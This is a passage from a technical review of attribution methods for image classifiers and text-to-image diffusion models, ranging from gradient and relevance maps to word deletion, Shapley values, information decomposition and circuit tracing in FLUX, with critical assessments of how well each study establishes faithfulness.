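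Cui and colleagues tested the signed version on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to a picture of a zebra. It was about as good as the positive-only version when they removed the highest-ranked patches first, and clearly better when they removed the lowest-ranked first. This set-up favours signed values because the zebra competes with the correct class and gets negative scores, so removing the lowest-ranked patches first removes the zebra early and accuracy initially rises. They themselves call such tests crude. A test that uses only the order of the patches cannot penalise a map for giving the background positive scores, as long as the object's scores are higher.

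### Choosing a method

The table summarises the practical differences. Its column on classes shows how the methods behaved in the studies above, which does not always match what their formulas imply.

| Method | Separates classes? | Backward passes | Suitable architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Poorly | One | Any differentiable network |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Poorly | Many | Any differentiable network |
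| Grad-CAM | Yes | One | Convolutional networks; transformers with a suitable layer |
| LRP | Poorly | One, with special rules | Networks with a rule for every type of layer |
| Attention rollout | No | None | Stacks of self-attention |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Partly | One | Self-attention, cross-attention and encoder-decoder models |

Rollout is a reasonable choice when the user can only run the model forwards and wants to see roughly where its information came from. Kibria and Lafond used it on photographs that each contain one labelled bird. They argued that a rollout map is still informative for such images, even though it doesn't depend on the class. The map can help show whether a classifier used the bird or the background, but not why it chose one species over another.

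To explain why a classifier preferred one class over another, the user needs gradients and often a better target than a single class score. Cui and colleagues used the difference between two scores. They examined a picture of a bald eagle that a classifier had labelled correctly, but whose official label was "kite". Their map showed that the classifier treated the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite". When they checked the training pictures, they found many bald eagles in the kite category. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, found attribution maps sufficient for simple biases like this one, but of little help to real users in more complex cases. With any method, it helps to draw maps for two different classes first. If they look the same, the map cannot explain why the model preferred one of them.

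Architecture matters most when a network has cross-attention. Chefer and colleagues applied the methods to DETR, an object detector whose decoder collects information from an encoded picture, and compared the maps with the outlines of the detected objects in 5,000 photographs. Gradient-weighted attention had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the 2020 version, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. All the scores were low, even though they had reduced the IoU needed for a match from 0.5 to 0.2. Rollout has no rule for cross-attention, so they combined it with the last cross-attention map, and its score partly reflects that improvised extension.

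## Applying gradients and relevance to image generators

An image generator has no class score to trace back, so the user must supply a target before taking a gradient. The user must also decide which part of the input receives the attribution and whether the calculation covers one denoising step or the whole generation.

### Target, input and steps

| Target | What the attribution explains | Main drawback |
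|---|---|---|
| Colour or brightness of one region of the finished picture | Why the region is red, dark and so on | Says little about which object is there |
| CLIP similarity between the picture and a text | Why the picture matches the text | Mixes CLIP's quirks with the generator's |
| Sum of the predicted noise at one step | Why that sum is high or low | Positive and negative values cancel |
| Prompt's effect on the predicted noise in one region | Which words steer that step there | Says nothing directly about the finished picture |

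For the user who asked for a blue house and got a red one, a suitable target is the average red value in the house's region minus the average blue value. The CLIP similarity for the whole prompt would not single out the house. The last target in the table compares predictions made with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

$$T_t=\sum_{i\in\text{region}}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)_i-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)_i\big)^2$$

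Differentiating a target with respect to the latent or the network's internal features gives a map of locations. To score words, the user differentiates with respect to the token vectors instead. The gradient for each token is a vector (of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5), which the user must reduce to a single score. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the target is to a change in the token's vector in any direction, while its dot product with that vector estimates the effect of making the word slightly stronger or weaker.

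The result also depends on whether the user takes this gradient at the text encoder's input or its output. At the output, any information about "red" in the vector for "house" counts towards "house". Taking the gradient at the input counts that influence towards "red" instead, because the calculation then includes the encoder's mixing of information between words. A cross-attention map can't make this correction.

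The choice between one step and the whole generation changes the answer even more. If each step computes $z_{t-1}=\Phi_t(z_t,c)$, the full derivative over $N$ steps is

$$\frac{dT}{dc}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\partial T}{\partial z_0}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial\Phi_t}{\partial c}$$

Each term follows the prompt's effect at one step through all the later steps to the picture. In an invented two-step generator, a word of strength $c$ sets the latent to $2c$ in the first step and adds $0.1c$ in the second. The full derivative of the final latent with respect to $c$ is 2.1. A gradient through the last step alone treats the earlier latent as fixed and gives 0.1, less than 5 per cent of the total. This correctly measures what the word did in the last step but doesn't explain why the picture looks as it does.

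### The cost of gradients

Tang and colleagues called gradient methods intractable because every pixel would need its own backward pass. They generated their images in 30 steps. The table shows how the number of passes depends on the number of targets, and assumes that one backward pass through the network takes a tenth of a second.

| What the user explains | Targets | Backward passes for 30 steps | Time |
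|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of a 512 by 512 picture | 262,144 | 7,864,320 | 9.1 days |
| Every value of a 64 by 64 by 4 latent | 16,384 | 491,520 | 13.7 hours |
| Each square of a 16 by 16 grid | 256 | 7,680 | 12.8 minutes |
| One summed target | 1 | 30 | 3 seconds |

Classifier-free guidance roughly doubles these figures because it makes two predictions per step. A single target still takes only seconds and yields scores for all the words at once. The objection therefore applies to pixel-by-pixel maps, while a coarse map of the whole picture takes only minutes.

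Even for pixel-by-pixel maps, the amount of computation depends on the direction of differentiation. Forward-mode differentiation computes derivatives during generation instead of working backwards afterwards. One run gives the derivative of every output value with respect to a single input number, such as a factor that scales one word's vector. An eight-word prompt would need eight runs, or 240 passes through the network, to produce a full-resolution map for each word. Tang and colleagues considered only backward passes.

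Their other objection, that even minor perturbations produced significantly different pictures, was aimed at perturbation methods but also applies to gradients. If the picture changes abruptly when a word is weakened slightly, a gradient through the whole generation may be correct and still be almost useless for predicting the effect of deleting the word.

Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory, because a backward pass uses the network's intermediate results. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a self-attention layer on the 64 by 64 grid has eight heads with 4,096 × 4,096 weights each. At two bytes per weight, one such layer takes about 268 megabytes per step, or 8 gigabytes over 30 steps. Fast attention code avoids storing these weights, but gradient-weighted attention needs them. A common solution is to keep only the latents between steps, about one megabyte in total, and recompute the rest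 when the backward pass reaches each step. This makes the calculation feasible but slower, since it adds roughly one forward pass per step.

### Attention rollout in generators

Attention rollout doesn't require choosing a target. Kibria and Lafond therefore ran it alongside gradient-weighted attention to separate a classifier's general pattern of attention from the evidence for one class. But according to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), rollout assumes that the identities of input tokens combine linearly through the layers in proportion to the attention weights. A U-Net doesn't fit this assumption.

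*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes rollout as treating each layer's attention matrix as a set of transition probabilities. A U-Net's convolutions also move information between locations, but they have no such matrix, and their weights can be negative. The size of the grid also changes. A matrix for 4,096 locations cannot multiply one for 1,024 locations without a further table that says how the locations correspond. Finally, the U-Net's shortcuts deliver an earlier version of the features alongside the processed one, and rollout has no rule for dividing the credit between them. (Changing grids also occur in some vision transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used rollout for an ordinary vision transformer but not for Swin-Tiny, which merges patches between stages.)

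A diffusion transformer with joint attention is a better match, because all its layers work on the same sequence of words and patches. Multiplying the matrices within one step gives a table whose image rows have two parts, $P_t$ for the contributions of image patches and $W_t$ for those of words. The user would then have to connect the steps. One possible rule is

$$M_{t-1}=(1-b_t)M_t+b_t\,(P_tM_t+W_t)$$

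where $M_t$ records how much each patch has received from each word so far. It starts at zero, because the initial noise contains nothing from the prompt. The share $b_t$ is the weight of the new prediction relative to the latent carried over from the previous step. It has no obvious value, since the sampler subtracts predicted noise instead of averaging two pictures.

Such a calculation could capture indirect influence that a word's cross-attention map leaves out. In Qwen-Image, for example, the object's identity passes from the image patches to formatting tokens and back, and rollout would include that route. It would still leave out the route by which a summary of the prompt modulates the network's features, because that route does not use attention.

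Attention sinks would be a serious problem for methods that multiply attention across layers, because even a moderate sink could dominate the explanation of the whole picture. Li, Yang and colleagues found that attention in the diffusion transformers they studied concentrates near the boundary between text and image and at the corners of the picture. Suppose one token receives 10 per cent of every position's attention in each of 24 layers and attends only to itself. With equal weights for attention and the residual connection, each layer passes 5 per cent of the remaining credit to the sink. After 24 layers, the sink has $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71 per cent, of every patch's row.

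Researchers have adapted gradients and relevance propagation to image generators. A limited literature search found no published attempt to do the same with rollout, though one may exist.

### Saliency maps for single steps

*Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (Park, Ju and Lee, 2024) adapted two tools for explaining classifiers to a latent diffusion model. Both tools produce a separate map for each of the 30 denoising steps.

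DF-RISE is based on RISE, a perturbation method that hides random parts of the input. DF-RISE multiplies the latent by a random mask, runs the network for one step and compares the output with that for the unmasked latent. It repeats this with many masks and adds up the masks, weighting each by how similar the two outputs are. A location gets a high score if keeping it tends to preserve the network's prediction. The method needs no gradients, and its similarity measure ignores average brightness and contrast, which mean little for predicted noise.

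DF-CAM is Grad-CAM with the sum of one step's output as its target. It needs only one backward pass per step, but the target is hard to interpret. Noise has positive and negative values around zero, so the sum carries little information about the picture. A feature that raises the prediction in one place and lowers it equally in another can shape the image without changing the sum. DF-CAM also discards negative evidence, even though lower values matter as much as higher ones here.

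Neither DF-RISE nor DF-CAM scores individual words, and Park and colleagues linked the maps to the prompt by visual inspection. In their examples, DF-RISE highlighted the heads of a horse and an astronaut in early steps, then spread to the rest of the scene. They also compared DF-CAM with graphs of how strongly each word related to the image features, and took agreement in a few examples as a demonstration of faithfulness. Agreement between two attributions cannot establish faithfulness, because both could be wrong in the same way.

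Their deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. The tests used 1,000 captions and measured the change in the picture with FID, a distance between image statistics that is low when pictures are similar. Deleting important parts should raise FID quickly, so high deletion scores and low insertion scores are good, the reverse of the usual directions. The caption of the results table gives the opposite directions, but the table's arrows and the explanation in the text agree with this reading. LIME, the main comparison, fits a simple model to the effects of many perturbations.

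| Order of removal | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| LIME | 0.595 | 0.693 |
| DF-RISE | 0.804 | 0.593 |
| DF-CAM | 0.701 | 0.553 |

Both tools beat a random order, but LIME did worse than random on both tests. The type of mask made a large difference. With the masks from the original RISE, the scores were 0.655 and 0.640, nearly the same as for a random order.

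Park and colleagues do not make clear whether they ran the generator again after deleting parts of an image. If they did, the test measures faithfulness, at least for changes to the latent. If they only blanked out parts of finished images and computed FID, the test shows which regions matter to the image network that FID uses, not which matter to the generator.

They also concentrated the 30 steps early or late in the process for 50 prompts and measured how strongly the pictures reflected the subject, relation and object of each sentence. Compared with even spacing, early steps lowered the subject's score from 21.61 to 19.98 and raised the object's from 17.61 to 18.51. This experiment intervenes on the generator, so it offers more direct evidence about timing than the maps do. But the differences are small, the paper gives no measure of their spread, and changing the schedule produces different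 pictures from the ones a user wanted explained.

### Relevance propagation for Stable Diffusion

*Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability* (Auman, Bhati and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool that applies LRP to the complete generation process. During generation, the tool stores more than 500 activation states along with the network's weights and latents. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, passing each latent's relevance to the step before. It produces heat maps for the image and bar charts of positive or negative relevance for the words.

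The procedure uses the last stored activation as the initial relevance, instead of a target chosen by the user. In LRP, this amounts to explaining the sum of that activation's values, so the result concerns the output as a whole rather than a particular object or colour. After each step, the system also rescales the relevance of the latent to keep the numbers manageable. Because this breaks conservation between steps, a word's scores at steps 2 and 30 are not on the same scale.

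Auman and colleagues describe the propagation inside the U-Net as a single operation in their algorithm, without giving its rules for attention or for the network's shortcuts. These rules matter because the simple proportional split fails in attention layers and can fail wherever two branches join, as Chefer and colleagues found in classifiers.

The heat maps can also show edges and textures that the relevance scores do not contain. The system turns the scores into pictures with Stable Diffusion's image decoder, which was trained on image latents, not relevance scores. Enlarging the score map directly, or propagating relevance through the decoder as well, would avoid this.

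In the main example, "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", relevance was scattered at step 2. The scores for "cat" and "sitting" had risen by step 13 and dominated at step 30, while "photo" and "window" contributed little. Auman and colleagues do not report removing "window" with the seed fixed to see whether the window disappears, though this would be an easy test.

They instead asked 35 people, 30 of them students, to rate the tool from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.38 for navigation and 3.77 for ease of understanding the plots. Participants rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at 1.97 before using the tool and 3.83 afterwards. There was no control group, so the improvement could have come from the explanatory text or the time slider instead of LRP. Some participants found the heat maps helpful for connecting words with regions, which is weak evidence of plausibility.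 Most questions were about usability, and none measured faithfulness.

### DiffuSAGE

DiffuSAGE comes from Yadeta's 2025 master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models*. Its target $F$ is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the picture, and its inputs are the token vectors $E_i$. It returns a score and a heat map for each word, and a score for each denoising step. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps.

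The thesis combines integrated gradients with Aumann–Shapley values. A Shapley value divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. The Aumann–Shapley version replaces these orders with a gradual increase of all the inputs together:

$$\phi_i=E_i^\top\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(aE)}{\partial E_i}\,da$$

This is the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, so combining the methods adds nothing unless the user picks a different baseline. The settings specify 25 points along the path at each of 100 steps, which means 2,500 backward passes per picture.

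The printed algorithm instead takes the plain gradient of the CLIP score with respect to each token vector at each step, without the path from zero, and adds up the results with a weight for each step. It doesn't specify how the gradient vector becomes a single score. Yadeta then rescales the word scores to sum to one and says that this satisfies the Shapley requirement of efficiency. But efficiency requires the scores to sum to the difference between $F$ for the full input and $F$ for the baseline. Rescaling doesn't guarantee this, because any set of positive numbers can be rescaled to sum to one.

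To make the heat maps, the algorithm multiplies each word's cross-attention map at each step by the size of the gradient with respect to the latent. That gradient is the same for every word, so any differences between the words' heat maps at a given step come from cross-attention. If "red" influenced the red house but attention to the word is low there, the gradient cannot correct the map.

Yadeta tested faithfulness by inserting and deleting tokens in order of importance. Here high insertion and low deletion scores are good.

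| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.702 | 0.635 |
| DF-RISE | 0.730 | 0.615 |
| DF-CAM | 0.693 | 0.604 |
| DiffuSAGE | 0.820 | 0.550 |

The thesis does not state how many prompts these averages cover or how much the results varied. The comparison is also hard to interpret because DF-RISE and DF-CAM score image locations, not words, and the thesis doesn't explain how they ranked the tokens. The thesis claims a 9.1 per cent improvement over DF-RISE in deletion, but its table gives 10.5 per cent. The test addresses the right property, but without these details it cannot show that DiffuSAGE is more faithful.

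A survey of 51 people measured plausibility. Participants saw heat maps for one picture of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, and 80 per cent correctly matched the map for "astronaut", 94 per cent the one for "horse" and 76 per cent the one for "Mars". For "a man drinking coffee", 21 participants thought "man" was the most important word and only 11 chose "coffee", the word that DiffuSAGE ranked highest. Yadeta treats agreement with the participants as support for the method and disagreement as a sign that it reveals something people overlook, so no survey result could count against it.

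The method was particularly inefficient for long prompts and runs of more than 100 steps, and Yadeta left out some high-resolution pictures because the graphics processor ran out of memory. With abstract or metaphorical prompts, the method often gave high scores to words that seemed irrelevant.

### Generators built from B-cos layers

Instead of explaining an existing generator, Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, trained one with layers that make attribution part of the calculation. Near a given input $x$, an ordinary network behaves like $W(x)x+b(x)$. The term $b(x)$ is a part of the output that no input can take credit for. A B-cos layer removes it and computes

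$$f(x;w)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector $w$ rescaled to length one. With $B=2$ and an input of length one, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 0.81, while a cosine of 0.5 gives only 0.25. During training, this favours weights that resemble the inputs they respond to, which makes them easier to interpret. A stack of such layers reduces to a single matrix for each input, so the output is exactly $W(x)x$ and each part of $x$ has a definite contribution.

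Bernold and colleagues made several other changes to use this in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They gave the U-Net the word fragments' original vectors instead of the text encoder's output, so that the encoder could not mix words, and masked the start, end and padding tokens so that these could not act as sinks. They chose a sampler that adds no fresh noise, and worked directly on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels to avoid needing a decoder. Each picture has six channels, one for each of the three colours and one for each complement, such as $1-r$ for red.

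Bernold and colleagues explain the output in terms of the prompt and treat the noisy image as a constant, although it helps determine the matrix $W(x)$. Two seeds can produce different penguins from the same words, and the difference between them then lies entirely in $W(x)$. The attribution still divides the picture among the words, including details that the noise determined.

A complete map would record the contribution of every token to all 24,576 output values, which takes too much memory to store. Bernold and colleagues instead sum the outputs over all pixels and channels, which gives one score per token in a single backward pass. This sum is a poor target because a colour value and its complement always add up to one, so every correctly encoded picture has the same total of 12,288. A word that adds 0.5 to a pixel's red value and subtracts 0.5 from the complement changes the colour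 but contributes zero to the sum. The reported scores differ between words, so the cancellation is evidently incomplete, but a target limited to one region and colour would be more informative.

The training set was 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. The test closest to faithfulness checked whether $W(x)x$ reproduces the generated picture. For "a penguin with green hat", the raw reconstruction was too dark, but after the colours were rescaled against their complements, the mean squared error was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7 per cent of the brightness range. This suggests that the matrix captures most of the calculation, but the figure comes from one picture generated in only four steps.

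On average, "flamingo" received 27.8 per cent of the relevance and "banana" 20.6 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for "a". These averages mainly show that the scores match what people expect of nouns and articles, which is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, although Bernold and colleagues take them as support for faithfulness. In a more useful example, the model failed to draw a shark, and the word "shark" received only 0.18 per cent. A low score could therefore warn users that the generator has ignored a word, which a cross-attention map rescaled to its own peak would hide. However, one example cannot show how often such warnings would be right, and the main experiments do not delete words to check the scores.

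The approach also reduces image quality, as Bernold and colleagues acknowledge. Because it requires training a new generator, it can't explain a picture already made with Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

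## Removing words or altering the model and observing the image

Attention maps and gradients come from a single run of the generator. In an intervention, researchers change something, such as a word or a layer's output, then run the generator again and compare the two images. This directly tests what changes the image, but it takes more computation, and the images are often hard to compare.

### Removing a word

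The simplest intervention deletes one word from the prompt and keeps the seed and all other settings. If $p_{-k}$ is the prompt without word $k$, the word's effect on the target is

$$\Delta_k=T(G(p,s))-T(G(p_{-k},s))$$

For the user whose blue house came out red, $T$ can be the average red value minus the average blue value in the house's region. A large $\Delta$ for "red" means the word helped to colour the house. $\Delta$ includes any influence that the text encoder passed from "red" into the vector for "house", because deleting "red" changes that vector too. The user must be able to fix the seed but needs no access to the network.

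Deleting "dog" from "a black dog on a white beach" leaves "a black on a white beach", which resembles few training captions. Replacing the word avoids this problem but measures its effect only relative to the replacement. If "cat" replaces "dog" and the target is whether an animal appears, the measured effect is zero, even though "dog" caused an animal to appear in the original image. Reports of such results should therefore name the replacement.

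Deleting each word of an eight-word prompt in turn requires generating eight more images. This leave-one-out procedure can mislead when words overlap or depend on each other. In the invented examples below, the target is 1 if the right object appears and 0 otherwise.

| Prompt | Object appears if the prompt contains | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "turboprop airplane" | Either word | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
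| "baseball bat" | Both words | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For words, the average over joining orders that defines a Shapley value becomes a sum over the sets $S$ of other words:

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $v(S)$ is the target for a prompt that contains only the words in $S$. The two prompts in the table get the same Shapley values, although the words are redundant in one prompt and depend on each other in the other. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two prompts, so reporting them alongside Shapley values is useful.

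Exact Shapley values for eight words require an image for each of the 256 subsets, including the full and empty prompts. At four seconds per image, this takes about 17 minutes for one seed, compared with half a minute for leave-one-out. Adding the words one at a time in random orders gives a faster estimate. Each order needs at most seven images besides those for the full and empty prompts, so 20 orders need at most 142 in total. Many subsets are fragments such as "a on a", so the scores partly reflect how the generator handles nonsense.

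### Keeping the scene comparable

A small change of wording can rearrange the whole image, even with a fixed seed, which was one reason Tang and colleagues rejected perturbation methods. If deleting "white" moves the dog from one end of the beach to the other, a pixel-by-pixel comparison marks both places. This is weak evidence about the effect of "white", because many other edits might have moved the dog too. A useful control is to make an edit that should not matter, such as changing "a photo of" to "a picture of", and measure how much the image changes.

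One remedy is to generate pictures from many seeds and count how often an object appears. Suppose a dog appears in 90 per cent of the pictures with a certain word and 70 per cent without it. If the pictures are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points with 20 seeds and 5.5 with 100, so only the larger sample gives clear evidence of an effect. But the average describes how the generator usually responds to the prompt, and may not hold for the one picture the user wants explained.

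The experimenter can also reuse the attention weights from the original run, as in Prompt-to-Prompt. This keeps the layout the same, so it suits questions about a word's effect on colour or material, but it can't show whether the word affected the layout.

Researchers can also change the prompt only from a chosen denoising step onwards. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, adding a concept partway through generation for 88 pairs of prompts with 20 seeds each. When they switched prompts early enough for the concept to appear about 90 per cent of the time, the CLIP similarity between the original and edited images was 0.77. With later switches, similarity rose to 0.89 when the concept appeared 50 per cent of the time and 0.93 when it appeared 30 per cent of the time. A later change therefore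 preserves more of the scene, but it shows only the word's effect during the remaining steps.

### Comparing predictions for the same picture

The scene cannot move if the experimenter keeps the finished picture and compares the network's predictions for it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, add noise to a picture and let the network predict that noise with and without the text. If the text improves the prediction, it carries information about the picture. For a perfect denoiser, the improvement gives the exact change in the picture's log probability:

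$$\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\frac12\int\big[E_\alpha(x)-E_\alpha(x\mid y)\big]\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the latent of the picture and $y$ is the text. $E_\alpha(x)$ is the network's average squared error when it predicts the noise without the text, at a log signal-to-noise ratio of $\alpha$, and $E_\alpha(x\mid y)$ is its error with the text. The squared error is a sum over locations, so it splits into a map. To isolate a word $w$ from the rest of the prompt $c$, the method compares predictions with and without that word at each location $j$:

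$$i_j(x;w\mid c)=\frac12\int\mathbb E_\epsilon\Big[\big(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)\big)_j^2-\big(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c,w)\big)_j^2\Big]d\alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_\alpha$ is the noisy latent and $\hat\epsilon_\alpha$ is the network's prediction. Kong and colleagues mostly use the squared difference between the two predictions, $\big(\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c,w)\big)_j^2$, in place of the difference between their errors. For a perfect denoiser, both versions have the same average over many pictures, and the squared difference is less noisy. But because it is never negative, the map can't show whether the word fitted the picture or contradicted it. Suppose the true noise at a location is 1.0 and the network predicts 0.6 without the word. Predicting 0.9 with the word reduces the squared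 error from 0.16 to 0.01, while predicting 0.3 raises it to 0.49. The squared difference between the predictions is 0.09 in both cases.

With 50 noise levels, analyzing one word takes 100 noise predictions, about as many as a 50-step generation with classifier-free guidance. Kong and colleagues suggest that the approach could work for generators available only through an online interface. The interface would have to return noise predictions for images and noise levels chosen by the user, which ordinary image services do not do.

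The information maps outline objects about as well as attention maps do. On a filtered set of COCO photographs, with 200 steps, the mean IoU was 33.6 per cent for conditional information, 35.4 for DAAM and 42.8 for the two combined, against 14.9 for a mask over the whole image. The information maps concentrate on distinctive details such as an elephant's eyes and tusks. In one example, the map for "airplane" was nearly blank because the caption also contained "turboprop", so "airplane" added nothing.

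Deleting a word with low conditional information should change the image little, and Kong and colleagues tested this on photographs. They used a deterministic sampler to find the starting noise from which the generator recreates each photograph, then generated it again without one word of the caption. In a picture of a woman in a hospital, "bed" had low conditional information, and the bed stayed when they deleted the word. Across the test pictures, conditional information predicted the size of the change much better than attention did. It also predicted where local changes would occur, but not where changes would occur when the whole scene changed. The method therefore avoids the problem of rearranged scenes when measuring information, but not when predicting the result of a deletion.

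### Words that duplicate or depend on each other

Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, extended this approach to separate the two cases that Shapley values confuse. They divide the information that two words $y_1$ and $y_2$ carry about a location into four parts:

$$i(y_1,y_2;x)=r+u_1+u_2+s$$

The redundancy $r$ is information that both words supply, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what each supplies uniquely, and the synergy $s$ is information that they supply only in combination. In "baseball bat", for example, synergy should be high because "baseball" makes "bat" mean a piece of sports equipment. The method calculates redundancy as

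$$r=\min_k\big[-\log p(y_k)\big]-\min_k\big[-\log p(y_k)-i(y_k;x)\big]$$

and sets $u_k=i(y_k;x)-r$. The synergy is whatever remains. The word probabilities $p(y_k)$ come from BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words, so the results depend partly on a model that had no role in making the picture.

A bright redundancy map is weak evidence that two words duplicate each other, because redundancy can be high when only one of them is informative. If the words are equally probable, the formula makes $r$ equal to the larger of their two amounts of information. Suppose "pizza" carries 3 units of information about a location and "sandwich" carries none. The redundancy is then 3, although they share nothing, and the unique information is 0 for "pizza" and −3 for "sandwich". If one word is more probable, $r$ is at least as large as that word's information, so its unique information is never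 positive.

This weakens one of the main findings. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew only one of two similar objects, such as a pizza but no sandwich, redundancy was high over the object it drew. Zawar and colleagues infer that the generator confused the two words, but the formula can give the same result if only "pizza" matched the object.

They also tested for bias with 188 occupations, assuming that high redundancy between a gender and an occupation indicates a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" scored 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female", while "babysitter" scored 0.24 with "male" and 0.53 with "female". A more direct test would be to generate many images of doctors without naming a gender and count the men and women.

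Word deletion provides better support, but only in a few examples. In a picture of a laptop and a mouse, redundancy was high over the mouse, and the unique information for "mouse" was low and spread out. Deleting "mouse" hardly changed the picture, whereas deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. Zawar and colleagues don't report how often such predictions are correct.

### Changing the prompt partway through generation

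A late change of prompt can also show when the generator commits to a concept. Sammani and colleagues start with a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switch at a chosen step to one that adds a concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". If $P_b\xrightarrow{\tau}P_c$ denotes a switch from the base prompt to the concept prompt at time $\tau$, the concept insertion success over $N$ seeds is

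$$\mathrm{CIS}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\text{the concept appears in }G\big(P_b\xrightarrow{\tau}P_c,\,s\big)\Big]$$

Time runs from $\tau=1$ (pure noise) to $\tau=0$ (the finished picture). A vision-language model checks whether the concept appears by answering a question such as "Is the person in the image old?" The main measure is $\tau_{50}$, the latest time at which a switch still succeeds in half of the pictures. A high $\tau_{50}$ means that the generator determines the concept early in the process.

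The experiments covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in five generators, with 100 seeds for each curve. Some images show a concept that the prompt doesn't mention, such as mountains in a landscape. Sammani and colleagues therefore discarded seeds that produced the concept from the base prompt and, if too few remained, also steered the base generation away from it. This makes the curves easier to interpret, but they no longer represent all seeds.

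Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later. For accessories, $\tau_{50}$ was 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.41 in SDXL and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Unusual combinations also had to be added early. SDXL, for example, could add a baby to a playground later than to a bus stop, so no single rule describes when all "objects" or "people" become fixed.

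Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which are rectified flows, generally committed earlier than the other models. Part of this difference may come from the time scale, because the same $\tau$ can correspond to different noise levels in different models. Comparing models at equal noise levels would remove this ambiguity.

Several checks suggest that the curves are reliable. Four vision-language models gave similar results for animals, and so did five wordings of the base prompt. An analysis of 1,000 seeds showed that 100 were enough for stable curves. However, the curves measure only whether a concept is present, so they don't capture a switch that makes a person look slightly older.

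Sammani and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, starting with the concept prompt and switching to the base prompt. This deletion test is often more relevant to an explanation, because the user wants to know how long the generator needed a word that was in the prompt. Deletion stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. At some steps, therefore, it can be too late to stop the generator from drawing an old person, even though switching prompts could still make another person old. Sammani and colleagues treat deletion as a secondary measure because its results were less stable across concepts and models.

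### From words to components

The experimenter can change one component of the network instead of the prompt. In causal tracing, the experimenter runs the generator normally and saves its internal states, then runs it with a corrupted prompt so that a concept disappears from the image. In a third run, the experimenter keeps the corrupted prompt but restores the saved state of one component. If the concept returns, that component carried enough information to produce it.

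Basu and colleagues used such experiments in 2023 to locate visual concepts in the text encoder, and the follow-up, LocoGen (2024), traced styles and facts to particular cross-attention layers. Attention maps can't provide this information, because a layer may attend strongly to a word without being necessary for the concept.

The *DreamReader* toolkit lets users patch, remove or steer components at chosen layers and steps. One demonstration used about 1,000 paired examples to train a small change to SDXL-Turbo's cross-attention outputs that adds spectacles. For the lion Simba, the change worked in the first half of the U-Net, but for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the second half. It also weakened the match between the Jack Sparrow picture and its prompt, lowering the CLIP score from 0.32 to 0.25. Where a concept can be added may therefore depend on the prompt.

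Whole layers and heads usually take part in many concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activation $h$ into more specific parts called features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and training pushes most of the strengths $z_i$ to zero for any given input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They can then test the label by changing the feature's strength and regenerating the picture. A feature can represent something that no word in the prompt names, such as redness anywhere in the picture, so it can reveal causes that word-by-word maps would miss.

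### Tracing circuits in FLUX

A sparse autoencoder describes one point in the network but doesn't show how earlier features produced a later one. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, used transcoders to study this. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. The researchers trained separate transcoders for text and image in the first 16 blocks of FLUX-schnell. In tests on three blocks, the transcoders were at least as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features.

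To explain one feature, they substitute transcoders for the feed-forward layers and hold the attention weights at their values for that picture. The calculation is then linear in the active features, so the explained feature's value before its activation function splits into contributions from earlier features:

$$A_i=z_i\,(g\odot m)^{\top}d_i$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the explained feature's value with respect to the state after the earlier layer, and $m$ is a gate through which that layer adds its output. Repeating this for the most important earlier features gives a graph of influences. Unlike attention weights, contributions can be negative, so the graph can show one feature suppressing another.

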